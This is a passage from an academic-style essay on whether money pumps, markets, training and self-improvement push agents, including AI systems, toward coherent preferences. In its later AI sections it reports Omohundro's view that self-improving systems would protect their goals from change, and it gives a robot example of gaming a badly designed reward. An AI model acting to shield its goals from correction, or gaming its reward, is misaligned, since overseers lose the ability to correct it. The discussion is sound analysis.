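Michael Smith took a more hopeful view in *The Moral Problem* (1994). He held that people have reason to do what they would want themselves to do if they were fully rational, and that all fully rational people would want the same things. By "coherent" he meant more than satisfying the axioms. He meant that desires form a unified whole, in which general desires explain and support particular ones. Suppose Ann, Ben, Cara and Dev are all in the same trouble, and someone wants to help the first three but does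 not care about Dev. They can make their desires more unified by adopting a general desire to help people in trouble, and they will then want to help Dev too.

This is a familiar way for people to become better, but a money pump would not cause it. Wanting to help three people and not a fourth violates none of the axioms, so the person loses nothing by keeping those preferences. Even if Smith is right about where full coherence leads, the losses that make up coherence pressure would stop well before an agent became fully coherent in his sense.

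The same process can also make someone worse, because the argument has the same structure whether the desires are to help or to hurt. Suppose Caligula wants Ann, Ben and Cara to suffer but cares about Dev. A general desire for everyone else to suffer would explain three of his four attitudes and remove the exception, so he would come to want Dev to suffer too.

Smith's defenders could answer that Caligula's desires are less unified than they look. He wants to avoid pain, so he has to treat his own suffering differently from everyone else's. A general desire for less suffering would cover both. This is a better argument than any that relies on money pumps, and it might persuade a thoughtful sadist. But Caligula could get the same unity by coming to welcome his own suffering too. He could also reply that the difference between himself and other people is not arbitrary, and many people who are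 not cruel believe the same about their own interests.

Smith's evidence for convergence was that moral argument often produces agreement, as it eventually did about slavery. This is real evidence about human beings, who mostly begin with some sympathy for others and a strong dislike of being mistreated. But these shared starting points may explain the agreement as well as coherence does. A good test would need agents that began with very different desires and reflected on them just as carefully. Smith accepted that convergence might fail, and thought that there would then be no moral facts.

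Parfit discusses a related theory, on which any desire gives a reason for acting if it would survive ideal deliberation, in which the person knows the facts and thinks clearly. A defender might say that nobody thinking clearly would prefer the end of the world to a scratched finger. Parfit replies that the defender could make this claim true by definition, but would first have to decide which desires are irrational. Otherwise the claim is a factual prediction that is hard to verify.

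Smith's claim about Caligula can be read in the same two ways. If Caligula is not "fully coherent" by definition, then the definition includes kindness, and an agent can satisfy all four axioms without being fully coherent. Otherwise, someone has to show that reflection would change him. The count of rankings does not rule out such a change, because it concerns only the axioms. But neither the axioms nor the losses that enforce them give any reason to expect it.

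### Whether coherence rules out anything at all

The count of one pattern in ten million took for granted that everyone agrees on what the ten options are. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has argued that without some such restriction, coherence is compatible with any behaviour. Let h be everything that has happened so far and a be what the agent does next, and define

U(h, a) = 1 if a is what this agent does after h, and 0 otherwise.

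The agent gets the highest possible score simply by acting as it does. The fruit trader who paid for 300 swaps and ended up with the original apple scores 300 out of 300. As Grace describes Shah's argument, even a creature that only twitches on the ground maximises this kind of utility function. So even if we know that an agent maximises some utility function, we cannot conclude that it pursues goals in the ordinary sense, let alone good or bad ones.

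The philosopher John Broome found a similar problem in the early 1990s. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, describes Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because cities bore him, and prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because it would be cowardly to turn down the mountains and stay at home. His preferences seem circular, but they stop being so if we treat staying at home as two outcomes, one cowardly and one not. He ranks staying at home without cowardice first, then Rome, then mountaineering, and staying at home as a coward last.

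That seems a fair description of Maurice, but the same method would excuse anyone's circular preferences. Filipović gives the example of Herb, an investor who wants only the highest return. He prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat, because of how he feels about each pair. If Herb claims that "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" are different outcomes, his preferences are no longer circular.

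If we allow this without limit, each of the ten options becomes nine outcomes, one for each alternative it could be offered against, making 90 outcomes in total. Each of the 45 choices then compares two outcomes that appear in no other choice, so the choices can never form a circle. Transitivity therefore no longer excludes any of the 35 trillion patterns.

One reply is that an agent may not actually have the preferences that would make its behaviour look coherent. Grace imagines an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The program might like that exact sequence of purchases. But if it wants its user to have money and a good membership, and weighs the two differently at each step, then it is wasting the user's money by its own standards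 and has a reason to change. Grace adds that coherence can be informative if it makes some kinds of behaviour more likely than others, even if it rules none out. Few agents that start out caring about money or points will end up caring about a precise series of twitches.

This depends on the agent having internal preferences that an observer could in principle tell apart from its behaviour. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a LessWrong post, proposes a test that needs only the behaviour. An agent counts as pursuing a goal if the shortest program that predicts its behaviour treats it as maximising a utility function. The twitching robot fails, because a program that prints "twitch" over and over is shorter than one that models the whole world and works out that twitching scores highest. A chess program passes a looser version of the test, also in the post,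 because the easiest way to predict its next move is to ask what would help it win. One reader objected to the looser version that people who know little about computers may find it easiest to predict their laptops by treating them as having goals, and their laptops are not dangerous. The test separates the robot from the chess program, but a program that played to lose would also pass.

Broome's solution was to count two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other, a principle Gustafsson also uses to defend money pumps. Cowardice may give Maurice a reason for such a preference, but the mere fact that Volkswagen was the alternative gives Herb none. Broome thought this refuted the moderate version of Hume's view, on which people may want anything as long as their preferences are consistent. Mamou (2018) reconstructs the argument in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation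 of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*. Unless Hume's followers limit how people divide outcomes, consistency does not constrain anyone's choices. But to set limits, they have to say that some preferences are irrational in themselves, which they wanted to avoid.

Others have looked for limits that do not judge what people care about. James Dreier suggested asking Maurice about a choice he could never face, between mountaineering and staying at home with the cowardice removed. His preferences are consistent if he would stay at home and circular if he would still go to the mountains. Filipović objects that Herb could also pass this test, by preferring Fiat-when-offered-with-Renault to Volkswagen. Mamou proposes including everything that matters to the agent in the description before applying the axioms, and using a separate theory to decide what a good description is. Filipović points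 out that Herb's odd feelings do matter to Herb, so that theory would have to exclude them on its own.

Broome's principle excludes Herb but is hard to apply. Filipović changes Maurice's story so that he would feel silly, not cowardly, if he turned down the mountains and then watched a documentary about them at home. It is unclear whether feeling silly is a good enough reason to divide staying home into two different outcomes, and Broome seems to need a list of rationally permissible feelings. Filipović would rather stop dividing outcomes and accept that Transitivity applies in some areas of life and not in others. Transitivity fits Herb's investments well, since he wants only money and one dollar is as good as another.

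If the outcomes are sums of money, pieces of fruit or numbers of patients saved, an agent cannot excuse circular preferences by redescribing the outcomes. Consistency then excludes almost every pattern of preference, but each option still comes first in an equal share of the consistent rankings.

Broome's principle does not exclude Caligula, even though it relies on a judgment about what is worth caring about. It only forbids preferences between outcomes that do not differ in any way that matters. The amount of suffering in the world clearly does matter, so the principle allows Caligula to prefer either more of it or less. Parfit's claim that it is irrational to want what is worth avoiding would rule out preferring more, but it would do so by judging the desire itself, and Caligula could go on violating it forever without losing any money.

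## When markets and experience make inconsistency costly

A money pump needs an exploiter, and in the examples so far the agent could trade with no one else. In *Safety in Markets*, Laibson and Yariv (2007) studied what happens when several exploiters compete for the same customer. They proved that a monopolist may be able to exploit consumers with unusual preferences, but that in a competitive equilibrium, where supply matches demand and nobody can set prices alone, no consumer makes a series of trades that leaves her with strictly less than she started with.

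Laibson (2018) illustrates this with apples in the lecture slides *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*. Someone who thinks that eating an apple will save their life may value it at $10,000,000, but a shop will sell them one at the ordinary price. If they think that only one farm's apples will work, and the farmer knows this, the mistake becomes expensive.

The consumers in the theorem are incoherent over time, which means that what they want today for tomorrow differs from what they will want when tomorrow comes. Parfit's man who ignores future Tuesdays is an extreme case. Laibson's example is an ordinary impatient person who has three units of food for day 1, two for day 2 and one for day 3. On any day, she gives all later food half the weight of today's. If c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the amounts she eats, she judges a plan on day 1 by

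ln c₁ + ½(ln c₂ + ln c₃)

and on day 2 by

ln c₂ + ½ ln c₃

Because of the logarithms, each extra unit on a given day adds less than the one before. On day 1 she treats days 2 and 3 alike, so she wants equal amounts on both. But when day 2 comes, she wants twice as much that day as on day 3, a change she did not expect.

| Food on days 1, 2 and 3 | With one exploiter | With competing traders |
|---|---|---|
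| At the start | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| After trading on day 1 | 2.91, 1.46, 1.46 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 |
| After trading on day 2 | 2.91, 1.84, 0.92 | 3, 2, 1 |

On day 1, a lone exploiter offers her a more even plan that she considers just as good as her own, and keeps 0.17 units. On day 2, he offers to make the plan uneven again and keeps another 0.16. She ends up with less food on every day.

If there are several traders, they can keep improving on each other's offers on day 1 until the winning trader hands over as much food as he receives. She moves half a unit from day 2 to day 3, moves it back the next day, and loses nothing. Her preferences are as inconsistent as before, but she no longer has a loss that might lead her to change them.

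The same reasoning suggests that competition would lower the price for the agent that pays $1 for each swap of fruit. One rival could offer the swaps for 90 cents and another for 80. If swapping fruit cost the traders nothing, the agent would eventually go round its circle for free. The theorem doesn't cover this agent, because it assumes time-separable preferences. That means that on each day the consumer has a utility function that adds up a separate value for each day's consumption, and no utility function can represent circular preferences. Selden and Wei (2015), in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, found another condition that rules out these losses without time-separability. It holds when the consumer would end up consuming the same amounts whether or not she foresaw her change of taste, and a single unchanging utility function describes those amounts.

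### Losses that no exploiter keeps

Trading usually costs something. If each trade used up 0.01 units of food, the impatient consumer would lose 0.02 units returning to the plan she started with, and no trader would gain them. A consumer who foresaw her change of mind would see that the two trades cancel out and would make neither. In an earlier version of their paper, Yariv and Laibson (2004) concluded that when trading is costly, Dutch books are plausible only if people wrongly predict their own behaviour.

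The consumer therefore loses money because she is wrong about what she will want on day 2. She can avoid the loss by correcting that belief, without changing what she wants on either day. In Laibson's example, this knowledge would protect her even from a lone exploiter, but some money pumps are designed to work on agents with foresight.

A consumer with this knowledge can still do badly in a competitive market. Suppose she starts with 2.5 units of food for day 1, 2 for day 2 and 1.5 for day 3. On day 1 she would happily keep this plan, but she knows that on day 2 she will trade some of day 3's food for more that day, which would leave her with about 2.5, 2.33 and 1.17. Since she can't protect the food for day 3, she prefers to eat more on day 1, and she ends up with 3, 2 and 1. She still has six units in total, so nobody has pumped her, but by her preferences on each of the three days, her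 inconsistency has left her worse off than her original plan would have. A binding contract on day 1 could prevent this. Laibson notes that it would have to allow for unexpected events and be impossible for a third party to undo, and that an irreversible contract is risky for someone who might have made a mistake.

The money one customer loses can also go to other customers. Suppose a bank account costs $100 a year to provide, and half of the customers each run up $90 in unexpected fees. Competition pushes the price of opening an account down to $55, where the banks break even. The naive customers pay $145. Customers who know about the fees avoid them, perhaps with $20 worth of effort, so the account costs them $75. A new bank with no hidden fees would have to charge everyone $100. If it taught naive customers about the fees, they would do better to stay with their old bank and avoid the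 fees there. Laibson calls this the "curse of education", because no firm can profit from correcting the mistake. These customers' preferences may be consistent, but the example shows that people can go on losing money in a competitive market without any firm having a reason to tell them.

### Who keeps their wealth in the long run

Losses might make a market more coherent even if nobody learned from them. Economists have argued that people who make trades that impoverish them will go bankrupt and stop affecting the market. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, asked the related question of whether wealth moves towards traders with accurate beliefs. The traders in their model already have consistent preferences, since each maximises expected utility over time, so the model shows which traits selection by wealth would favour among coherent agents.

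They first assume complete markets, in which traders can bet on every possible outcome. Suppose two equally patient traders have $100 each and bet on repeated tosses of a fair coin. One thinks heads has a 50% chance, and the other thinks it has a 70% chance. If they have logarithmic utility, each divides their stake between heads and tails in proportion to their beliefs. If they stake everything, they put a total of $120 on heads and $80 on tails, so a ticket that pays $1 on heads costs 60 cents. If the coin lands heads, the accurate trader has $83 and the other has $117. If it lands tails, the accurate trader has $125 and the other has $75.

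A head multiplies the ratio of the accurate trader's wealth to the other trader's by 5/7, and a tail multiplies it by 5/3. One head and one tail together multiply it by 25/21, a gain of about 19%. The same arithmetic describes how 20 tosses corrected the person who thought a coin was biased. In *The Market Organism* (2006), a conference draft, Blume and Easley show that wealth in this example shifts between traders exactly as probability shifts between hypotheses under Bayes' rule. The market price is the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by their wealth.

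Patience matters too, because patient traders spend less of their wealth and reinvest more. A discount factor, β, measures how much weight a trader gives to a payoff one period from now compared with the same payoff today. If p(x) is the true probability of outcome x and q(x) is the probability the trader gives it, the trader's survival index is

s = ln β − Σ p(x) ln[p(x)/q(x)]

The sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero if the beliefs are exactly right and grows as they get worse. Blume and Easley prove that if a trader's index is lower than another trader's, the first trader's consumption almost surely shrinks towards zero.

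Suppose a patient trader thinks a fair coin has a 55% chance of landing heads, and a less patient trader knows it is fair. The patient trader's divergence is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.55) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.45), or about 0.005.

| Trader | Discount factor | Belief in heads | ln β | Divergence | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient but wrong | 0.99 | 55% | −0.010 | 0.005 | −0.015 |
| Accurate but less patient | 0.98 | 50% | −0.020 | 0 | −0.020 |

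The patient trader wins despite being wrong, and would still win with any belief between about 43% and 57%. If payoffs are logarithmic, then over 1,000 tosses the accurate trader's consumption typically falls by a factor of about 170 relative to the patient trader's. Luck could change that figure a great deal, but over 10,000 tosses it would hardly affect who wins. As the patient trader comes to own almost everything, the price of a $1 ticket on heads settles at 55 cents, although the ticket is worth only 50 cents. Selection by wealth can therefore leave a false belief in place if the person who holds it saves enough.

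The index includes nothing else about the traders' preferences. Their payoff functions, which describe how much they gain from consuming more and how much they dislike risk, do not affect who survives. Each function only has to be smooth and increasing, with each extra unit worth less than the last and the first units extremely valuable. The model has a single good and does not consider what people want it for. It does favour one preference, patience, but that is not necessarily a good one. A patient Caligula would outlast a philanthropist with equally accurate beliefs who spends quickly because people need help now.

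These results can fail in incomplete markets, where traders cannot bet on some outcomes. Blume and Easley describe an excessively optimistic trader who saves too much and eventually dominates the market. Traders' payoff functions, and therefore their tastes, can also affect who survives in such markets. But these tastes are still attitudes to risk and to consuming more of one good, so they give no reason to expect a kinder trader to do better.

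### What people learn from losing money

Psychologists have known since the 1960s that people's choices often conflict with the prices they state. For example, many people choose an 81% chance of £4 (the safe bet) over a 19% chance of £18 (the long shot), but put a higher price on the long shot. This preference reversal makes their preferences circular. If someone prices the long shot at £5 and the safe bet at £3, an exploiter can sell them the long shot for £5, exchange it for the safe bet and buy that back for £3, leaving them £2 poorer.

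Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, review experiments in which researchers exploited people in this way. In 1990, Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu required participants whose choices and prices conflicted to make the losing trades. The participants soon stopped giving exploitable answers, even for new pairs of bets. Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003), in *Rationality Spillovers*, found that the lesson carried over to hypothetical choices with no risk of exploitation, including lotteries whose prize was an experience such as seeing a grizzly bear.

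The participants could have removed the conflict by choosing the long shot, but they mainly lowered the price they put on it instead. They apparently treated the price as the mistake, and they may have been right. In Loomes and colleagues' experiment, the average price people put on the long shot was higher than its expected value of £3.42, although most people dislike risk when they choose between bets. The participants became better at pricing gambles, but there is no sign in the results that what they wanted had changed.

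It is also unclear whether participants needed to lose money for these effects to appear. In 2007, Cherry and Shogren reported similar effects when they explained money pumps with hypothetical examples and took no money from participants. They also found that experience of money pumps, real or hypothetical, lowered the prices people put on unlikely prizes in other settings. Some participants may have learned a general rule against overpricing unlikely prizes rather than a way to check their answers against one another.

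Loomes and colleagues doubt that these experiments reveal much about ordinary markets. Outside a laboratory, they argue, people rarely meet an obvious money pump except in a confidence trick. People probably protect themselves through a simple habit, such as ignoring unsolicited offers at the door or by e-mail, rather than through consistent preferences.

They therefore tested whether people become more consistent in a market without an exploiter. They divided 175 students into 33 groups of five or seven. The students bought and sold the safe bet and the long shot in auctions. Each auction ran for six rounds, and the students learned the market price after each one. At the end, the students chose between the two bets. One round or the final choice, picked at random, counted for real money.

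The auctions reduced another inconsistency, people's tendency to ask for more money to give something up than they would pay to get it. The reversals were harder to reduce. In the table, an opposite reversal means choosing the long shot but putting a higher price on the safe bet.

| Result for the 175 participants | Round 1 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between asking and buying price, long shot | £1.46 | £0.53 |
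| Average gap between asking and buying price, safe bet | £0.60 | £0.40 |
| Usual reversals, using asking prices | 49 | 42 |
| Opposite reversals, using asking prices | 10 | 19 |
| Usual reversals, using buying prices | 39 | 41 |
| Opposite reversals, using buying prices | 10 | 12 |

With asking prices, total reversals rose slightly, from 59 to 61. The difference between the two results makes sense if people correct only the errors that cost them money. Someone who asks too much for a bet may miss a good sale, and can ask for less in the next round. But no trader in the auction compared a participant's price for the long shot with their preference for the safe bet, so a participant could keep both without a loss that would reveal the conflict.

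The experiment was limited to six rounds, and the participants made the final choice only once. Among the traders whose bids set the market price, the usual reversals fell from ten to three with asking prices but rose from five to eight with buying prices, and these numbers are too small to test. The design did avoid a bias that may have affected a 1996 experiment by James Cox and David Grether. They found fewer reversals after repeated auctions, but the participants' asking prices also tended to follow earlier market prices. Those prices came from the low end of what sellers had asked, so people may have lowered their price for the long shot by imitation. Loomes and colleagues used the middle price instead.

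*The Market* (List and Millimet, 2008) found evidence, in field experiments with more than 800 people, that market experience makes preferences more consistent. The study also set up bargaining markets at a shopping mall with more than 380 people aged 6 to 18. Even when all the buyers were irrational by the study's test, the results converged on the point where supply meets demand. If a market can work this well with inconsistent buyers, an efficient price is no evidence that the traders have become consistent, and the market may put little pressure on them to do so.

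### How much there is to take

The strength of coherence pressure depends partly on how much an inconsistency could cost. In *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011) devised an index of this cost for shoppers, whose preferences they inferred from their purchases at different prices.

Suppose apples cost $2 and pears $1 one week, and a shopper spends $10 on four apples and two pears. The next week the prices swap, and she spends $10 on two apples and four pears. Each week, the basket she bought in the other week would have cost only $8. Her first purchase therefore suggests that she prefers the basket with more apples, and her second suggests the opposite. An exploiter able to trade at both weeks' prices could buy each basket when it cost $8 and sell it to her when she was paying $10. He would make $4 on her total spending of $20, so her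 index is 20%.

Echenique and colleagues applied the index to records of households' food purchases. They found many violations of the axioms of consistent choice, but most would have let an exploiter extract only a small sum. Once they allowed for errors in the data, they could not reject the hypothesis that the consumers were rational. A household with consistent preferences may also show small violations if, for example, it cooks for guests one week or stocks up for the next.

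The amounts are hypothetical, because no one was actually exploiting these households. Finding the violations also takes work. In a comment on the paper, Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues showed that calculating the average or median index is computationally hard for large sets of purchase records. If most inconsistencies are worth little and are hard to find, shoppers can keep them for a long time.

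On Polymarket, an online market where people bet on future events, traders look for inconsistent prices and make real money from them. Prices are coherent if they obey the axioms of probability. If only three candidates can win an election, tickets that pay $1 if each one wins should cost $1 in total. If they cost 50, 30 and 17 cents, a trader can buy all three for 97 cents and be sure of getting $1. This is a Dutch book against the market's prices, and traders call it arbitrage.

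*Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil, 2025) estimates that arbitrageurs made about $39.6 million on Polymarket betting markets that ended between April 2024 and April 2025. About $29 million came from mispricing among the outcomes of a single event, as in the election example. Another $10.6 million came from "yes" and "no" tickets on the same outcome, and only about $95,000 came from logically related markets, such as one on who would win the presidency and another on the margin. The most successful account made just over $2 million in 4,049 transactions, and the top ten accounts made about a fifth of the total.

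The size of the total depends heavily on what counts as arbitrage. Saguillo and colleagues grouped each account's purchases over about an hour and counted sets that left out some unlikely outcomes. Prices can change a lot in an hour, so some of these traders may have made separate bets that happened to fit together. Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, applied stricter rules to the same period and found only $291,424. They required a trader to complete a full set of tickets within ten minutes, or to buy tickets and convert them through Polymarket's own software within about ten seconds. They also excluded pairs of "yes" and "no" tickets on the same outcome, because Polymarket lists them as two views of the same offers. In a week of data from May 2026, they found only 20 isolated mismatches between the two views, which they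 attributed to errors in the data feed.

Their data also show how the pressure depends on how easily traders can collect the profit. A trader who buys "yes" tickets on all three candidates has to wait for the election result to get the $1. "No" tickets on all three pay $2 in total, because two candidates must lose, and Polymarket will convert the set into $2 immediately. In order books from April and May 2026, Gebele and colleagues found 2,098 episodes in which "yes" tickets were too cheap compared with the rest, but only 36 in which "no" tickets were. This is what one would expect if traders remove an inconsistency faster when they can get their money back at once and reuse it.

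Even so, inconsistent prices lasted at least 50 minutes in 366 of the 624 episodes examined for duration. Most of the others ended within seconds or minutes, with a median of 16 seconds for "yes" tickets. The typical profit from a conversion also fell, from about $1 in the first half of 2024 to about 8 cents by early 2026. More competition among arbitrageurs may explain the fall, although the kinds of markets on offer also changed.

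A trading fee can make an inconsistency unprofitable to exploit. Cotton (2026) proves in *Non-Convex Market Makers* that this happens whenever the fee is at least as large as the guaranteed profit per ticket. Polymarket charged no fee per trade in the year that Saguillo and colleagues studied, but a fee of one cent per ticket would have eliminated the profit from buying the three tickets for 97 cents. The same fee would remove the average profit from betting against the most coherent language model in Andrews and Sarkar's study, but it would barely reduce the profit from betting against the least coherent one.

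The arbitrageurs profited from whoever had offered the mispriced tickets, but those people need not have had inconsistent beliefs. As with Rabinowicz's married couple, the inconsistency may lie between people. One trader might have sold the ticket on the first candidate too cheaply, and another the ticket on the second. The arbitrageurs corrected the combined set of prices, which reflect how likely people think an event is, not whether they want it to happen. A trader who hopes for a war and one who dreads it would lose the same amount by offering the same tickets at the same price.

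## Whether training and self-improvement make AI systems coherent

Shoppers and traders can keep many of their inconsistencies because others would earn too little by finding and exploiting them. AI systems may face stronger pressure to become consistent, because they might look for contradictions in their own preferences and remove them, and the people who build and train them can alter them directly. Writers on self-improvement call an agent coherent if a single utility function describes its preferences. Most training experiments so far have tested the narrower question of whether a model's probabilities obey the axioms of probability.

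### An agent that rewrites itself

Steve Omohundro's company, Self-Aware Systems, worked on AI that could understand and change its own workings. In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, Omohundro (2007) described an agent that prefers being in San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. It keeps driving in circles, wasting time and energy, even though no one is exploiting it. Omohundro called such a flaw a vulnerability, meaning anything that uses up an agent's resources with no benefit by the agent's own standards.

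Omohundro compared this agent with a bird that mistook its reflection in his family's car bumper for a rival. The bird flew into the bumper for hours and came back every day for a month. If birds had evolved among shiny bumpers, males that ignored them would have left more offspring. Evolution makes animals rational, he argued, but "only in the situations that actually occur". A self-improving system can consider situations it has not yet met, and if it finds one in which it would waste resources, it has an incentive to change itself first. In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), he concluded that this process would lead such systems to converge on the rational agent of von Neumann's economics.

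Self-improvement could correct more inconsistencies than the other proposed routes to coherence, because the agent could respond to losses it had never suffered. It also requires the most from the agent, which must understand its own preferences and be able to rewrite them. But the conclusion that self-improvement would make the agent coherent is too strong, because an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid these losses by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down.

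Omohundro did not expect self-improvement to make a system's goals better. He thought a system would protect its utility function by copying it and storing the copies securely, because a changed function would lead to behaviour that is bad according to the current one. Omohundro (2007) allowed that some exceptional systems would want to change their utility functions. For the rest, becoming coherent would tend to preserve whatever goals they had at the time.

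An agent that is still incoherent must use its conflicting preferences to decide whether to repair them. Suppose it considers an apple exactly as good as $1 and also exactly as good as $2. It can sell its apple for $1 and buy it back for $2. It then has the same apple and $1 less, but by its own comparisons neither trade made it worse off. If it accepts everything those comparisons imply, it will consider losing $1, or even $100, as good as losing nothing. It could then equally approve of becoming more coherent or less coherent.

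A direct preference for more money over less would give the agent a reason to reform. But that preference conflicts with the ones that made the trades acceptable, and the agent needs a reason to favor it over them. Grace says it is unclear whether a genuinely incoherent creature should, by its own standards, want to reform, though she guesses that in practice such creatures often do. People usually treat a pointless loss of money as a sign that something has gone wrong. An AI system might share this habit if it learned from people or its designers built it in, but the habit does not follow from the axioms.

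### Selection from outside

Designers and buyers avoid this problem because they can judge an agent's waste by their own standards. Grace counts their choices as a second route to coherence and competition between coherent and incoherent agents as a third, but she does not work out either in detail. Both could work even if the agent never noticed a loss.

Buyers penalise poor overall performance. Suppose two purchasing assistants each manage a $10,000 budget. One wastes $50 on upgrades that it later reverses but finds $400 in discounts, while the other wastes nothing but finds only $300. A buyer who compares the totals keeps the first assistant despite its inconsistency. If the wasted $50 bothered the designer, the easiest remedy might be a rule that the assistant must ask before changing an order. The rule would stop the loss without changing the preferences that caused it. Neither the buyer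 nor the designer would do anything about an inconsistency that did not affect the accounts.

In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task many times, and training makes the individual actions that led to high scores more likely. Suppose a warehouse robot earns one point for a delivery, minus 1% of what remains for every step. A direct route of 20 steps earns 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82. Taking the box to the wrong shelf and back adds ten steps, which lowers the score to 0.99³⁰, or about 0.74. Training will make this detour rarer, even though no exploiter profits from it and the robot never reflects on its preferences.

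This result depends on the scoring rule. If the robot instead earned a point each time it put a box on a shelf, it could earn more by taking the same box down and putting it back all day, and training would reinforce that behavior. Even a well-designed score corrects only the conflicts that arise during training. The robot may learn never to carry a box in a circle but still have circular preferences among three kinds of battery that it has never had to choose between. In this respect, the robot is more like Omohundro's bird than his self-improving machine.

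### Whether coherence makes a system pursue goals

Many people worry that if these pressures make AI systems more coherent, the systems will also be goal-directed, which roughly means that they will act in similar ways across situations, gather resources and steer towards particular results. Rohin Shah argued in 2018 that coherence arguments do not entail goal-directedness. AI Impacts explains that he relied on the point that every behaviour, even a creature's twitching, fits some utility function.

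Grace illustrates the point with a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The traveller wanted a holiday, so the airline has not money-pumped them.

She replies that coherence can still make some behaviour more likely, because an agent that looks coherent from outside may have conflicting preferences inside, as the program that bought the gym membership might. She imagines two couples in parked cars. One couple is enjoying a chat. The other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea, and each partner blocks the other's plan. Neither car is moving, but the second will probably drive off once the couple settles the dispute. Similarly, a twitching creature with real preferences might stop twitching once it resolves the conflicts among them.

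Grace expects such reforms to make agents more goal-directed on average because they remove waste, such as the waste when her two drivers take turns at the wheel. An agent with harmful aims would also become better at achieving them, so she concludes that the force towards coherence pushes "at least weakly toward risk".

Nobody knows how strong the pressure toward coherence is. Grace points out that people still make inconsistent choices in the Allais paradox after hundreds of thousands of years. She adds that this is weak evidence about machines, because computers have quickly acquired some abilities that took humans that long to develop. Other forces may also have kept people inconsistent, for example if hypocrisy benefits social animals. The coherence arguments may not apply to a system that has only behavioral tendencies and nothing inside it that resembles a preference.

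Another reply to Shah relies on how people train AI. A system that liked going in circles for its own sake would do badly at almost any long task scored on its final result, so training would tend to remove that liking. This seems right, but it supports Shah's point about the theorems. The scores, which the developer chose, make the system care about results. Coherence only describes how a system that already cares about results would pursue them consistently.

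### Whether learned systems remain collections of habits

DragonGod made a more sweeping objection in the LessWrong post *Contra “Strong Coherence”*. A system is strongly coherent, in DragonGod's sense, if its decisions are well described as maximising a single, fixed utility function over states of the world. Humans and other animals do not fit this description, and DragonGod doubts that trained neural networks will either. The post draws on shard theory, Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's proposal that values are influences on decisions. Particular contexts activate these influences, and past rewards have strengthened or weakened them. On this view, a trained agent has something like a collection of habits.

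DragonGod's main evidence is that fear, play, friendship and love helped the ancestors of humans and other mammals to survive and reproduce. Mammals came to want these things for their own sake, and no single desire for reproductive success replaced them. This is good evidence that selection for one result can produce many separate values, but weaker evidence about what happens when an agent can examine and change those values, which few animals can do. DragonGod calls the argument low-confidence speculation and asks for experiments on whether systems become more coherent as developers train them for longer.

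One commenter accepted most of the habit theory but still expected agents to become more coherent over time. The agents' habits would stop interfering with one another, and the agents would resolve conflicts they noticed among things they cared about. They would not need to adopt one utility function for everything, because that would mean changing themselves in ways their present values oppose. DragonGod made this point by asking the sceptics whether they would take a pill that turned them into maximisers of a simple utility function.

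Another commenter replied that people who refuse the pill could still build a machine that maximises a utility function. An incoherent agent might do the same. In principle, it could wrap any capable mind in a program that lists possible plans, scores each against a fixed goal and carries out the best. The commenter called this inefficient and a very bad idea for most goals, but possible. DragonGod answered that nobody knows how to design a powerful system directly, and that the search processes that produce such systems do not produce utility maximisers. That may be true today, but an AI system able to design its successors might not face the same limits. If it built a coherent successor, that successor would have whatever goal the system chose to put in the program.

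### What next-word training rewards

Language models get most of their knowledge by learning to predict the next word in existing text. The loss for each word is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. A model that gave it 80% has a loss of about 0.22, and one that gave it 20% has a loss of about 1.61. The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each word comes next in the text. One of DragonGod's commenters thought that models trained only this way would be fairly coherent, meaning that what they do in one context would not undermine what they do in another.

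Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, proves that training can produce incoherent beliefs even if it succeeds perfectly. Suppose two authors, Anna and Boris, each wrote half of the training text. Anna always writes that one river is longer than another, and Boris always denies it. Anna writes formally 80% of the time, and Boris writes casually 80% of the time. A model that has learned these frequencies exactly will give the claim a probability of 80% after a formal question and 20% after a casual one. An exploiter can buy a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true from the model for 20 cents in a casual conversation, then sell it back for 80 cents in a formal one, making 60 cents whichever river is longer.

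In general, if each author uses their favoured style a fraction (1 + ρ)/2 of the time, the exploiter's profit on the pair of tickets is ρ. More text by the same authors would not reduce this profit, and neither would a larger model, because the model already has the lowest possible loss. Each answer is coherent on its own, and the answers conflict only across conversations, which next-word training never compares.

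Dragonevskiy accepts that the model has done nothing wrong, since a formal style is evidence that Anna is writing. But he points out that when a user asks the question, the choice of style reveals nothing about rivers. He describes the defect as a mismatch between what training rewards, which is predicting what a text will say, and what users need, which is to know what is true. The theorem shows how the problem can arise, but not how large it is in any particular product, because real training text has far more than two authors and developers usually train a model further before they release it.

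Dragonevskiy also tested four small models (1.5 billion to 7 billion parameters) already trained to follow instructions. He had planned to abandon the project if every model's typical inconsistency within a single question format, measured by Andrews and Sarkar's arbitrage profit, was below 0.05, and it was. He then compared answers across formats, using yes-or-no questions in Russian and true-or-false questions in English, and found average guaranteed profits of 0.02 to 0.15 per unit staked. Because he made this comparison after the planned test had failed, he used it only to design new experiments. An exploiter could make no profit from the largest model's answers about capital cities, but could make a median profit of 0.43 from its answers about which of two mountains is higher.

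### Training against a betting adversary

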